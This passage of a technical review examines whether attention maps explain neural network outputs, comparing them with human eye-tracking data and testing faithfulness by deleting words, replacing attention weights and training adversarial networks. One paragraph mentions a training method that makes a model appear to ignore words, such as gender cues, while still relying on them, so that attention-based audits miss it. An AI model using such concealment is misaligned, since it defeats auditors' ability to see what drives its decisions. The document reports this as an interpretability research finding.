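| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central map | 0.458 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

Both networks did worse than the central map, which is the same for every image and question. The saliency model's high score also depended on the center, and it disappeared when Das and colleagues removed the center-biased maps. They found it promising that the better network then came out ahead, but its correlation of 0.114 is low. It's hard to say how low, because they did not report how well people agree with each other on the remaining questions.

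The more accurate network's attention also correlated slightly more with human attention, and Das and colleagues suggested that accuracy and this correlation might improve together. But *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites research on vision models in which heatmaps became less like human attention as accuracy increased.

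The workers who made the VQA-HAT maps already knew the answer to each question and were preparing the image for someone else, so the maps are not quite a record of where people look when they answer a question. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) points out that workers who unblur irrelevant regions add noise. Das and colleagues themselves raise a more basic problem. If the question is which animal is in the picture, any region that includes the cat is sufficient to answer it, whatever the region's size. Many different maps are therefore equally good, but correlation with one human map gives higher scores to those that resemble it.

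### Eye movements in reading

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares attention weights in sentiment classification with readers' eye movements. With a window of four words, the words highlighted by attention and by gaze overlapped by about 50 percent in the ZuCo eye-tracking dataset and about 40 percent in another, ETSA-II. Both overlaps were higher than those between attention and random values.

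These percentages are less impressive for shorter sentences, where more overlap occurs by chance. Two random choices of four words overlap by 20 percent on average in a sentence of 20 words, and by 40 percent in a sentence of ten. Gaze is also harder to interpret when people read than when they look at photographs. Readers have to look at most words to read a sentence, so a glance at a word is weak evidence that it influenced their judgment.

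### Regions for each reasoning step

In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) object that VQA-HAT has only one map per question, although answering a question can take several steps that concern different objects. They therefore used GQA, which provides a list of operations for every question and a scene graph for every photograph. The scene graph records the objects in the photograph and their positions, attributes and relations to each other. They reduced GQA's 127 types of operation to eight: *select*, *filter*, *relate*, *query*, *verify*, *compare*, *and* and *or*.

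Hudson and Manning give the example "What color is the apple on the white table?", which has four operations. Under the rules that Chen and colleagues set out more fully in *Attention in Reasoning*, each operation has its own image regions:

1. Select "table": every table in the scene graph.
2. Filter "white": the tables from step 1 that are white.
3. Relate "apple" to the table: the white table and the apple.
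4. Query "color": the apple from step 3.

"Verify" checks an attribute instead of asking for one and gets its regions in the same way as "query". "Compare", "and" and "or" combine the regions from several earlier steps.

Some questions concern an object that isn't there, such as "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" when the answer is no. For these questions, Chen and colleagues use up to 20 other objects in the scene that most often appear together with the missing one. This is a rough substitute, since a person who looks for a bottle and finds none has no reason to look at any of these objects in particular.

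### Calculating AiR-E and the grounding score

AiR-E, the score that Chen and colleagues propose, measures whether a region gets more attention than the rest of the image. If A(x) is the attention at pixel x, μ is the average over the whole map and σ is the standard deviation, the first step is to standardize the map:

A*(x) = (A(x) − μ) / σ

A region's score is the average of A* inside its bounding box, the rectangle around the object. A score of 0 means the region gets average attention, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation more than average.

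An operation can have several regions, but for most operations only the highest-scoring region counts, so a map does well on "select table" if it highlights any one of the tables. "Relate", "compare" and "and" need several groups of objects, so Chen and colleagues take the best score in each group and average these scores.

Hudson and Manning had already published a simpler measure with GQA. Their grounding score is the share of a model's attention that falls on the region the question or answer refers to.

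Suppose a photograph consists of ten equal cells. The white table covers two of them, the apple covers one, a brown table covers another and the rest is background. Three models produce these maps:

- Map A puts 0.55 of the attention on the apple and 0.05 on each other cell.
- Map B puts 0.24 on the apple and on each cell of the white table, and 0.04 on each other cell.
- Map C puts 0.109 on the apple and 0.099 on each other cell.

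The average cell value is always 0.1. In map A the standard deviation is 0.15, so the apple scores (0.55 − 0.1)/0.15 = 3, and every other cell scores (0.05 − 0.1)/0.15 = −0.33. For "relate", the average of these two scores is 1.33.

| | Select table | Filter white | Relate apple | Query color | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| Map B | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
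| Map C | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.31 |

Map A gets below-average scores for the first two operations because it leaves out the tables. If the photograph contains only one apple, the model can answer the question without attending to the tables, just as any brown cube would be enough in Kim and Lee's example. AiR-E still lowers the model's score for omitting an annotated step that isn't needed to answer the question.

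Map C has the same AiR-E scores as map A, although it spreads attention almost evenly. Standardizing divides out the size of the differences in attention, so a region that barely stands out can get the highest possible score. The grounding score does separate the two maps, but it does not adjust for the size of the region. The apple and the white table cover 30 percent of the photograph, so completely even attention would score 0.30. This makes it easier to score well on a question about a large wall than on one about a cup.

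AiR-E has the opposite problem with size, because smaller regions can reach higher scores. A region that covers 4 percent of an image can score at most 4.9 (√(0.96/0.04)), and one that covers 1 percent can score up to 9.9. If some operations tend to concern smaller objects than others do, the operations' scores are not directly comparable.

### What people and models attend to

To find out how people score, Chen and colleagues chose 1,422 questions about 987 GQA photographs. The objects relevant to a question cover at most 4 percent of the image, so people have to search for them. Twenty participants wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read each question for as long as they liked, saw the photograph for three seconds and then answered, correctly 77.64 percent of the time. For each of the 934 questions that received both right and wrong answers, Chen and colleagues made one map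 of eye fixations for the right answers and another for the wrong ones.

They compared these maps with the attention of UpDown, a well-known question-answering network of the time, which they trained with different types of attention. In the object-based version, the network divides its attention among objects that a detector has found in the image. In the grid version, it divides its attention among the squares of a regular grid. *Attention in Reasoning* reports the following AiR-E scores:

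| Operation | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | Object-based attention | Grid attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.14 |

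On every operation, people who answered correctly had higher AiR-E scores than people who answered incorrectly. This is good evidence that AiR-E measures whether someone looks in useful places. On six of the eight operations, even the people who answered incorrectly scored higher than the object-based network.

The grid network's scores are close to zero, so it gave the relevant regions hardly more attention than the rest of the image. Hudson and Manning found a similar gap with their grounding score. MAC scored 82.24 percent and a second network 78.47 percent when they received the image as detected objects, but experiments with a grid gave only 43 percent. Hudson and Manning take this as a sign that the score is reliable. The gap also arises because the detector has already removed much of the background, and its boxes have the same form as the annotated ones. Part of a high score can therefore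 come from the detector rather than from the network's attention.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a right answer. MAC had a grounding score of 82.24 percent on GQA but answered only 54.06 percent of the questions correctly. In *Attention in Reasoning*, the object-based network had both its highest AiR-E and its lowest answer score, 0.287, on the "query" operation. Chen and colleagues think the network found the right object but often failed to recognize the details needed to answer.

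Across individual questions, the correlation between AiR-E and correct answers was modest. For people it ranged from 0.05 for "filter" to 0.33 for "compare". For the object-based network it ranged from −0.02 for "filter" to 0.33 for "query", and for the grid network from −0.17 to 0.24. The highest correlation, 0.33, accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in performance.

Attention had some effect on the network's answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced a trained UpDown network's attention with random weights, answer accuracy fell by 7.39 percent. When they replaced it with the annotated regions, accuracy rose by 8.00 percent. So the network can use better attention, but the effect is small for a component that people often treat as the explanation of the answer.

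A likely reason is that attention does not limit a network the way gaze limits a person. People see fine detail only where they look, so someone who never looks at an apple may not know its color. A network receives the whole image at once, and Chen and colleagues note that the network can pick up features of the relevant object without focusing on it.

This would also explain why people's gaze follows the order of the operations and MAC's attention doesn't. Participants who answered correctly moved on to the regions for the later operations in the third second. MAC's attention matched the regions for the third or fourth operation best throughout, much like map A. A person has to find the white table before finding the apple on it, but a network has both available from the start, so it may not need to attend to them in that order.

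### How much people agree

Disagreement between people limits how well any model can match human attention. In VQA-HAT, two people's maps for the same question have an average correlation of 0.623. A model can score higher than this, although researchers often treat such a figure as the maximum. Suppose each person's map combines a pattern that everyone shares with some independent variation. If two people's maps correlate at 0.623, a map of the shared pattern alone would correlate with each of them at about √0.623, or 0.79. A model could reach 0.79 by predicting the average map, which is easier to predict than any one person's.

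Averaging over people also makes human agreement look higher than it is between individuals, because personal differences cancel out. Chen and colleagues split their participants into two random halves and measured how well one half's map separated the places where the other half looked from the rest of the image. The result was 0.895 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of this agreement does not depend on the question. Chen and colleagues had gaze data on at least two questions for each of 299 photographs, and the maps for two questions about the same photograph had a rank correlation of 0.709. The correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as people began to look for different things. A model that ignores the question and predicts where people generally look in a photograph could therefore match human gaze quite well. Recording only the later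 fixations would make the comparison more demanding.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are language models that also take images, have largely replaced the networks that Das and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested. Recent comparisons of the newer models' attention with human gaze have given more favorable but still mixed results.

Christian and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. One group described each scene, and the other described what a person in it was paying attention to. Neither task involved answering a question about the image, so the results are not directly comparable with AiR's. Christian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a model's map and each participant's gaze, then expressed it as a percentage of the average correlation between pairs of participants. They repeated the calculation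 after removing the effect of people's tendency to look at the center.

| Map compared with people's gaze | Describe the person's attention | Describe the scene | Same two tasks, center removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78%, 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54%, 32% |
| Small recurrent model | 89% | 89% | 68%, 54% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2%, −3% |
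| Outlines of all people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92%, 72% |

Molmo and Qwen3.5 are vision-language models with several billion parameters. Christian and colleagues trained the small recurrent model themselves, with about 63 million parameters and the same kind of attention as Bahdanau's translation network. It matched gaze about as well as Molmo before the correction for the center. Molmo was clearly ahead after the correction, so its attention follows the content of the individual photograph. But when the task was about people, an outline of the people in the photograph, which involves no model, matched gaze better than Molmo did.

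The percentages look high partly because participants agreed so little with each other. The maps of two participants correlated at only 0.272 in the first task and 0.248 in the second. Molmo's correlation with people was 0.234 in both tasks, below the 0.264 that the better of the two older networks reached on VQA-HAT. If the reasoning about a shared pattern applies here too, a perfect prediction of the average person would reach about 0.5, and Molmo's correlation is less than half of that.

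The match with human gaze also depends on which attention head is measured. Molmo has 784 heads and Qwen3.5 has 128 in the layers that Christian and colleagues examined. For each task, they chose the head that best matched human gaze, and they used separate photographs for choosing and testing to rule out a lucky match on a few images. The score therefore describes only the most human-like head, which may have little influence on the output. It does not apply to a map from another head or to an average of all heads.

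The recurrent model's maps are a real example of map C. Christian and colleagues estimate that its attention covered about 195 of 196 image regions, whereas people's gaze covered 18 in one task and 26 in the other. Rank correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the order of the regions. In the first task, the recurrent model matched people best by this measure before the center correction, yet its map would look almost uniformly shaded unless someone increased the contrast.

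*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) avoids some of the problems with general viewing habits by varying the task. Zhang gave two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, 4,887 photographs and told them either to search for an object or to view the scene freely. The search predictions were closer to the gaze of people searching than to the gaze of people viewing freely, and the reverse was true for the free-viewing predictions. A fixed preference for the center can't produce this result, because it would give the same map under both instructions. The pattern also appeared in signals from the models' internal layers.

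Some comparisons use only the model's output. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, prompted GPT-4o to predict where attention would fall in 33 images and compared the predictions with the gaze of ten people. They found broad agreement, which shows that the model has learned something about where people look, but the attention it predicts need not resemble the attention it uses to produce answers.

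### From resemblance to understanding

Agreement with gaze measures how human-like a map is, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Suppose a model always answers "red" to questions about the color of apples because most apples in its training data were red. If its attention is concentrated on the apple, the map will score well on VQA-HAT, AiR-E and GQA's grounding score, even though the answer doesn't depend on the apple's color in the image. The map is then as misleading as the one for the film-review model that only counts words.

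Conversely, a map with a low score can still be informative. *Attention in Reasoning* describes a question about a paper bowl that the model answered correctly while attending to the wrong place, probably because few bowls are made of paper and it could guess. The low score is right that the map is a poor guide to the bowl's location, but the map also usefully suggests that the model did not inspect the bowl. Training the model to produce a more human-looking map could remove this hint without stopping the guessing. Generated images, in which the relevant objects are known exactly, would make the annotation more accurate but would not solve this problem.

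Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, argue that human attention is not very relevant for analyzing networks, because networks often reach decisions differently from people. In one test, they blurred the image completely. For about a quarter of the questions in one dataset, the probability that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, assigned to its answer fell by less than 30 percent. The image contributed little to those answers, so comparing the model's attention with human gaze would reveal little about how the model reached them.

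Their argument applies to faithfulness, but human-like attention could still help readers. People may find it easier to follow a model that attends to the table first and then to the apple, as long as its attention affects its answer. Das, Chen, Christian and their colleagues didn't test this. Their participants looked at photographs, and none had to predict a model's answers from its attention maps. AiR's questions would suit such a test well. An experimenter could compare maps with high and low AiR-E for the same questions to see which ones help people predict the model's answers after a change to the image.

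Without that test, it's risky to train models on these scores. Chen and colleagues trained UpDown to attend to the annotated regions step by step, and its accuracy on GQA rose from 51.31 to 53.46 percent, whereas Kim and Lee reduced MAC's performance by training it with Total Length of Transition. The trained UpDown's AiR-E exceeded people's on "and" (2.40 compared with 2.20) and "verify" (4.05 compared with 3.63), but this doesn't show that its reasoning is easier to follow than a person's. An earlier method that trains on human-like attention maps reduced accuracy to 49.96 percent and lowered AiR-E on every operation.

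Researchers have nevertheless continued to use gaze for training. *ChartGaze* (2025) penalizes differences between a model's attention and people's gaze on charts, with more weight on the places where people looked most. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) uses recorded fixations to train a model that links each written reasoning step to a location in the image and needs no gaze data after training. If such a model agrees with human gaze on new images, the training has generalized, but the agreement is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers than it would be for a model trained without gaze data.

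## Removing or replacing what attention highlights

To test whether a model used the parts of the input that its attention map highlights, researchers change the input or the attention weights and check whether the output changes. Comparing attention with gaze or annotations cannot show this. The tests can run on any number of inputs without participants or gaze data. They measure faithfulness, so they provide only indirect evidence about people's understanding.

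### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark for language models that highlight parts of a text to support their outputs. It combines datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering with a standard set of scores. In every dataset, people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Two of the scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, don't use these markings and have become standard tests of faithfulness.

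Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it reads the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

where p always refers to the class the model predicted from the full text. Suppose a model calls a film review negative with a probability of 0.90. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the model loses little when it sees only the highlighted words. Both scores can range from −1 to 1. Comprehensiveness is negative if the model becomes more confident without the words that supposedly convinced it.

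Attention gives every word some weight, so the researcher has to decide how many words count as highlighted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) averages each score over several cut-offs, from the top 10 percent of the text to the top 50 percent.

A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose the model that labels every review of fewer than five words negative has a map that shades "dull" in "the plot was dull". Sufficiency is a perfect 0, because "dull" alone is still a short review and the model still labels it negative. But comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a bad score, because "the plot was" is a short review too and removing "dull" changes nothing. Low comprehensiveness doesn't always mean that a word was irrelevant, though. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious" and either would be enough for a negative label, removing only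 "dull" has little effect.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out that tests of this kind assume each part of the input contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" violates this assumption. Removing "not" turns mild praise into criticism, but removing it from a sentence without "bad" might have no effect, so no single number describes how important "not" is.

### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

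Researchers can also leave the text as it is and change the attention weights. Jain and Wallace did this in their 2019 paper, which also compared attention with other measures of importance. In trained models, they first shuffled the weights randomly among the words, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while keeping the output almost the same. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Kim and Lee also used for Total Length of Transition. Its maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

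For many texts, the search found very different attention weights that led to essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace regarded these alternative weights as equally plausible explanations, which would mean that the original weights are not the reason for the output.

Such alternatives exist because different weights can produce the same average. Suppose a review has three words whose vectors, taken alone, would give it scores of 3, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both produce an average of 2, so the rest of the network receives the same score even though the two maps have no word in common. A review of 179 words allows far more combinations.

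In the same year, Serrano and Smith tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* whether attention ranks the vectors that the attention layer receives by their importance, a weaker requirement than explaining the whole model. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Without the rescaling, the summary vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

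The tested models sort questions by topic or predict review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. The table shows how often the decision changed in models that attend to sentences.

| Dataset | Highest weight set to zero | Random other weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The sentence with the highest weight mattered more than a random one, but in at least 85 percent of cases the model made the same decision without it. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because these models usually divided their attention among ten sentences or fewer.

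They then set weights to zero one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, starting with the highest weights should change the decision after few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with an order based on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random one. But for each of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that lets each vector take in information from other words), the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

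Without the encoder, each vector represented only its own word. Decisions then changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the earlier caution that a weight applies to a position and its surroundings, not to a single word.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. The search for alternative weights bypassed these parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so it did not show that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one of several valid explanations, so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one false.

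"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests on the classification tasks. The simplest used networks trained with the same weight on every word. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper excludes these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

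They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The attention maps remained similar on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, but varied considerably on hospital records of patients without diabetes. This makes the alternative weights that the computer search found for these records less remarkable. The maps are still no better as explanations, since each training run would give a reader a different one.

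The third test was to train an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions but attends to different words. Its training minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

for each text. TVD is the difference between the predictions of the adversary (a) and the original, or base, network (b). KL is a measure of how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets how much this difference counts. On IMDb film reviews, with λ at 0.001, the adversary had an F1 of 0.905 compared with the original's 0.902, although the average divergence between their attention maps was 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. So trained networks can perform equally well with very different attention, which largely confirms what Jain and Wallace suspected. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this but found the computer search had exaggerated the effect. For one review that began "brilliant and moving performances",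 the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversary still spread its attention over several.

The fourth test uses the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights highlight useful words, they should help this network too. The table compares its F1 scores with those of an LSTM, the original type of network, which reads the whole text in sequence.

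| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
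| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words or that the adversary's map is unfaithful. The adversary may have moved information about "brilliant" to another word's position and attended there. The weight on that position would then reflect what the adversary used, even though it wouldn't help a network that processes each word without context.

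#### How far the dispute generalizes

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes the opposite criticism, that the adversary is too constrained. It has to copy the original model's prediction for every text, including the mistakes, so it is likely to learn similar patterns and similar attention. The training may therefore miss alternatives that a freer search would find. A large divergence is also ambiguous, because the adversary may have found a second good explanation for the label.

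The task matters too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applies the adversarial training to question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and finds that it did not produce different attention on these tasks. One possible reason, cited by Bastings and Filippova (2020) in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, is that attention matters less when a model classifies a single text than when it relates two. For example, equal weights substantially reduce a translation model's performance, but random weights hardly affect text classification. The dispute therefore mainly concerned tasks in which attention had little effect on performance.

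Bastings and Filippova also describe a training method that makes a model assign little attention to certain words while still relying on them. A developer could use it to hide that a model relies on words that reveal a person's gender. Any audit that only inspects attention maps could miss this.

### AtteFa

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove explanation methods unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs. The paper calls for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input.

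Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the adversarial training into such a measure, AtteFa (short for "attention faithfulness"). They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) during training as well, which has a known maximum, so they no longer need λ. After training the adversary, they calculate

AtteFa = min( (TVD / 0.5) / (JSD / 0.693), 1 )

where 0.5 and 0.693 are the largest values the two differences can have in their setup. A score near 0 means that the adversary found very different attention without changing its predictions. A score near 1 means that it had to give up imitating the original. On SST, the LSTM's adversary had a TVD of 0.034 and a JSD of 0.626, which gives 0.068 / 0.903, or about 0.08.

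To check their measure, AtteFa, Amini and Kosseim made artificial reviews in which some words express a sentiment and every other word is "something". Attention should be hard to replace, and AtteFa therefore high, when only one word is informative. For a network that processes words separately, AtteFa was 0.82 with one informative word per review and almost 0 when every word was informative. For an LSTM, it was only 0.03 even with one informative word. Amini and Kosseim explain this with the sentence "football is life". A network that processes words separately can identify the topic as sport only by attending to "football", but an LSTM can copy this information to "is" and attend there instead.

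On real datasets, neither model's attention was very faithful by this measure. The LSTM's average scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, and the simpler network's from 0.19 to 0.44.

A high score can also mean that training failed to find an alternative that exists. When a quarter of the words in the artificial reviews were informative, the simpler network's adversary scored about 0.5 in five of nine training runs and below 0.005 in the other four. In those four runs it imitated the predictions perfectly, with a JSD close to the maximum, so good alternatives existed and the other five runs missed them. Amini and Kosseim report only the average of 0.27, which hides the difference between runs. The lowest score across runs would be safer to use.

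AtteFa works only for models with two possible outputs and a single attention head. With several heads, an adversary could swap the heads' roles and appear to attend differently without changing anything of substance. Most current models would therefore need a modified version of AtteFa.

### Replacing attention with other attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone should try to rescue attention. In the papers behind the dispute, the goal was to find the words that mattered most for an output, and the assumed user was a model's developer. Other methods were designed for exactly this purpose. One of them, gradient × input, gives word i the importance

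∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

where f(x) is the model's output for the class in question and xᵢ is the vector that represents the word. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the vector, and multiplying it by the vector itself estimates how much the word contributed. Other methods trace the output back through the network layer by layer, or remove each word in turn and measure the effect.

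These methods take into account all the calculations between the words and the output, while attention weights describe only one point in between. Saving computation is not a good reason to prefer attention either, since gradients take only one extra pass through the network.

The argument is convincing for developers, but it doesn't settle which attribution method to use or how to test it. A method that ranks words by removing them has an advantage on a test that also removes words. Bastings and Filippova also limit their argument to this user and goal. They cite an experiment in which people completed a task faster with attention trained on human markings than with ordinary attention, so attention may still be useful to readers.

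### Inputs unlike any in training

The main technical objection to deletion is that the model may respond erratically to the text that remains. A model trained on complete sentences has probably seen few fragments like "gorgeous seductive". In the first example, removing the highlighted words lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40. If removing the same number of random words lowered it to 0.45, most of the drop would be due to the damage to the text, and the comprehensiveness of 0.50 would be almost meaningless.

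Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address this in two ways. They compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size, and they repeat the test with a different way of removing words. For each text, they keep the top 20 percent of tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s(x) is the model's score for the full text, s(r) its score when only the highlighted words remain, and s(∅) its score for an empty text. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the highlighted words outperform. A win rate of 50 percent is no better than chance, and they count a result as positive evidence only if the win rate is at least 55 percent.

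In one example, attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model's score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. Replacing them with words from other texts in the dataset gives a score of 0.61, and retention drops to 0.39. The win rate also falls, from 92 to 68 percent, although the highlighted words are the same.

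Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The table shows selected win rates for attention, in percent. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. IMDB contains long film reviews, and SST-2 contains short ones.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
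| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is highly faithful by one test and worse than random by the other. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of method determined whether attention scored above the 55 percent threshold. But gaps as large as Llama's are rare. On the three datasets with shorter texts, deletion gave the higher result in about two thirds of cases, and the median gap was only 1.7 points.

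Replacing words keeps the text at its normal length, which may be why it gave higher win rates on most long reviews, where deletion leaves only scattered words. But the inserted words carry meanings of their own. In e-SNLI, a single new word can change whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, but the two methods can agree and still share a flaw, because both leave the highlighted words in text that nobody would write.

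Comparison with random sets may matter more than the choice between deletion and replacement. Basu and Chakraborty also applied their method to steps of written reasoning. Their verdict differed from that of plain comprehensiveness in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only plain comprehensiveness was favorable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the win rate was 20 percent. Removing almost anything had a large effect, so a high score showed little about the chosen steps.

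The results with random sets also complicate the case for replacing attention. With deletion, attention fell below 50 percent in 4 of 28 combinations, and a gradient method did so in 14. The gradient method often selected words like "a" at the start of a sentence and left out "gorgeous". A developer therefore can't assume gradients are more faithful, though this doesn't refute Bastings and Filippova, who endorse no particular method.

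Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers and heads to get these figures, so an individual head might do better or worse. The figures also depend on the wording of the prompt. The win rate for GPT-2's attention on short reviews ranged from 43 to 73 percent across five versions of the same instruction.

### Dependence on the model's confidence

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences between probabilities, so they also depend on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and removing the highlighted words lowers the probability of its answer to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Comprehensiveness is 0.45 if the initial probability was 0.95 but only 0.10 if it was 0.60, even though the words were equally necessary in both cases.

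Tropeano and colleagues encountered this problem when they removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models to make them smaller. They tested each version on eight datasets. Their attributions came from LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, rather than from attention maps, so the results are about the scores and not about whether attention is faithful.

The scores often changed even when accuracy did not. In the most striking case, Llama-3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, removing one layer only lowered accuracy from 0.821 to 0.820, but comprehensiveness for LIME fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, it was back up to 0.342. The model's reasons are unlikely to have become obscure and then clear again. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that lower confidence explains part of the general decline in the scores. They also consider whether removing layers discards information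 the explanations depend on. Dividing by the model's initial signal, as in the retention formula, reduces the effect of confidence but becomes unstable when that signal is close to zero.

Researchers can also intervene on attention by removing layers. Earlier research cited by Tropeano and colleagues found that some models could lose up to a third of their attention layers without performing worse on certain tasks. An attention map from a layer that can be removed this way is unlikely to explain the model's output, even if the map looks sensible.

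### Why people should not judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot recognize a faithful explanation, and that the same objection applies to answer keys made by people. Markings such as those in *ERASER* record which words should support the right answer. But an explanation also has to account for wrong answers, and for right answers that the model reached for bad reasons.

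A model might call a review positive whenever it mentions a famous director. In a review that calls the director's new film a masterpiece, people would mark "masterpiece". A faithful attention map would highlight the director's name instead, so it would have no overlap with the human marking. Removing the name would change the output but removing "masterpiece" would not, so the deletion test would correctly identify what the model relies on. The human marking would not, even though it reflects a reasonable reading of the review.

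Jacovi and Goldberg consider confusing the two standards especially dangerous when the stakes are high. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

The available evidence supports treating faithfulness and overlap with human markings as separate. Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rate for each e-SNLI text with the overlap between the model's highlights and those of human annotators, measured as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Across three models and two attribution methods, every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a correlation of 0.14 or more. GPT-2's result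 is less informative than the others because its accuracy in their prompt tests was only 31 to 34 percent, about chance for a task with three possible answers, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that is guessing to rely on the words people mark.

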